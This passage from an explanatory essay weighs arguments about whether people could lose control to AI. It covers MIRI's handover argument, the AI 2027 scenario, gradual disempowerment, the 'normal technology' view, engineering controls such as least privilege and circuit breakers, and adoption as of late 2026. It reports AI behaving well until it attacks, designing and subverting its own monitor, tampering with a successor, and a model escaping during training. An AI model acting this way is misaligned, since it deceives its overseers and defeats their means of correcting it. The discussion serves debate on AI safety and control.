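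In its essay, MIRI also doubts that people would take control back once they depended on AI. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. Similarly, if a hospital saves 100 patients a week, and 200 once it starts using an AI, then removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die every week, even though nobody thought the hospital was failing before it had the AI.

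The Edison story is fairly weak evidence, because a tribute doesn't justify cutting off a hospital's electricity. On 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and cleared the country's airspace in under three hours. They could act that fast because the emergency was obvious and one agency had the authority. If an AI seemed to be working well, there would be no obvious emergency.

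Sceptics say that an AI with no physical means of its own couldn't seize armies and factories. The handover argument is compatible with this, and neither *AI 2027* nor MIRI's essay shows otherwise. By the time the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario attacks, it already commands enormous numbers of robots and drones. The sceptics may be right about an AI without such means, but that wouldn't protect anyone if people gave the AI power before it had to take any.

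In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI having a hostile plan. They argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government funded by oil needs its taxpayers less and is often less answerable to them. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, every government could be in that position, even if each AI did only what its owner asked. People could still vote, but companies run by AI would have more money to spend on influencing voters, and officials who relied on AI advice would write the rules for those companies.

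*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats a gradual loss like this and a sudden hostile takeover as different routes to the same permanent loss of control. The gradual route would produce no failed attack to warn people, and a search for scheming AIs would find nothing. But it would give voters years to tax or restrict AI while they still had influence. The argument holds only if they miss all those chances, which is possible but very hard to predict.

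### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people won't hand over so much control. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in charge of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, what an AI can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. For people to lose control, capability must turn into power, and the AI must then use that power against them. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AI will become powerful, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they think people can prevent it from turning into power.

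One reason is that people are slow to trust AI where errors can do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers can't let them learn by crashing.

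Organisations also take time to change. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

A simple calculation shows how much costly errors can slow adoption. Let *B* be what an organisation gains from an AI in a year, *L* the cost of a serious error, and *q* the average number of such errors a year. The AI is worth using if:

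*B* > *q* × *L*

Suppose an AI would save both a software company and a chemical plant $10 million a year. If a serious error costs the software company $1 million, the AI is still worth using if it makes almost ten a year, and the company will soon find out whether it makes more. If an explosion at the plant would cost $5 billion, the AI is worth using only if it causes fewer than one every 500 years. To be 95 per cent sure of this from experience alone, the industry would need about 1,500 years of operation without an explosion, or 15 years at 100 plants. If the supplier replaced its model every few months, much of that experience would be irrelevant.

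Such caution, like that of military commanders, offers little protection against an AI like Agent-5, which would behave well until it attacked. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AIs to help detect lies. In *AI 2027* these methods partly work, but the committee decides that the results are inconclusive. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how people would respond to an ambiguous warning.

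Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is secret and it raises problems of its own. This leaves a serious gap in their argument as a reply to *AI 2027*, where armies that are afraid of falling behind give the AI its weapons.

### Controls besides human approval

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve everything an AI does would work well. They expect that the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win, much as in MIRI's example of the two investment firms. They prefer the kinds of control that engineers already use on other systems.

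Suppose a water company lets an AI decide how much chlorine to add to the supply. Under the principle of least privilege, the AI gets only the access it needs, so it can change the dose but can't buy chemicals, read staff email or edit its own records. A circuit breaker stops the pump if the dose passes a fixed limit, whatever the AI has ordered. Auditors test the AI before the company starts using it and again every few months. Between audits, separate monitoring software alerts an engineer, who can reverse any change, if the readings look odd.

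These controls don't require anyone to be cleverer than the AI or to check thousands of doses, but the AI must not be able to tamper with them. OpenBrain ignores least privilege when it puts one AI in charge of both research and security, and it later lets Agent-5 design much of the system that monitors it. Least privilege is much harder to apply to an adviser than to a chlorine pump, because a general who wants good advice has a reason to show the AI everything.

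### Replies and revised positions

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and will then become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) makes the narrower point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily go on behaving like earlier technologies.

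The narrower point is correct, but the AI Futures Project's answer is mostly about capability. An AI that had improved itself enormously would still need somebody to connect it to a chemical plant, or a way to connect itself. In *AI 2027*, people connect it because they fear China.

The scenario's dates have also slipped. Lifland told AXRP that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. When they published it, they still considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note saying they didn't know exactly when such AI would arrive, and Kokotajlo was by then talking about 2030 or so. A few extra years would give governments time to install better controls, but also give companies time to hand over more work.

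The two camps wrote a joint essay for Asterisk that month, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth. But both camps agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself.

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on how fast AI is improving. They call AI transformative, expect rapid progress to continue, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

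Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to keep institutions as they are. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Reforms like this could save many lives, but they would also weaken the argument that slow institutions keep AI from gaining power. Limiting AI's power would then depend more on deliberate controls. Kapoor and colleagues call for more resilience, meaning that society should be able to withstand failures that nobody prevented.

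### Where adoption was fast and slow by late 2026

People have handed over work fastest in software, above all at the AI companies. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Two years later, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, though about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This fits MIRI's argument quite well. In *AI 2027*, the trouble also starts when people hand over this work, because an AI that helps build its successor has a chance to tamper with it.

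Organisations have moved more slowly where mistakes can kill. The Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California brought in generative AI to help staff search technical documents, not to run the reactor. But individuals don't always wait for their organisations. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors in 2024 and found that one in five already used tools such as ChatGPT in their work.

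People have also taken authority away from AI after things went wrong. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the business never recovered. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure, but let them keep operating in cities. OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training after one of them escaped.

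These cases are evidence that people sometimes take jobs back from AIs. But each followed a visible failure, and none of the AIs was very hard to do without. Passengers who couldn't get a Cruise taxi could call a different one. The cases are much weaker evidence that people would take control back from an AI that a whole government depends on and that has never visibly failed.

Google handed control of its datacentre cooling to an AI more carefully. In 2016 the AI recommended ways to save energy, and staff carried them out. This took a lot of their time, so by 2018 Google had let the AI control the cooling directly. But a separate local system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could return to the old rules at any time. The generals in *AI 2027* have no such fallback, because by the time they might want one, the AI has designed their weapons and subverted the system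 meant to monitor it.
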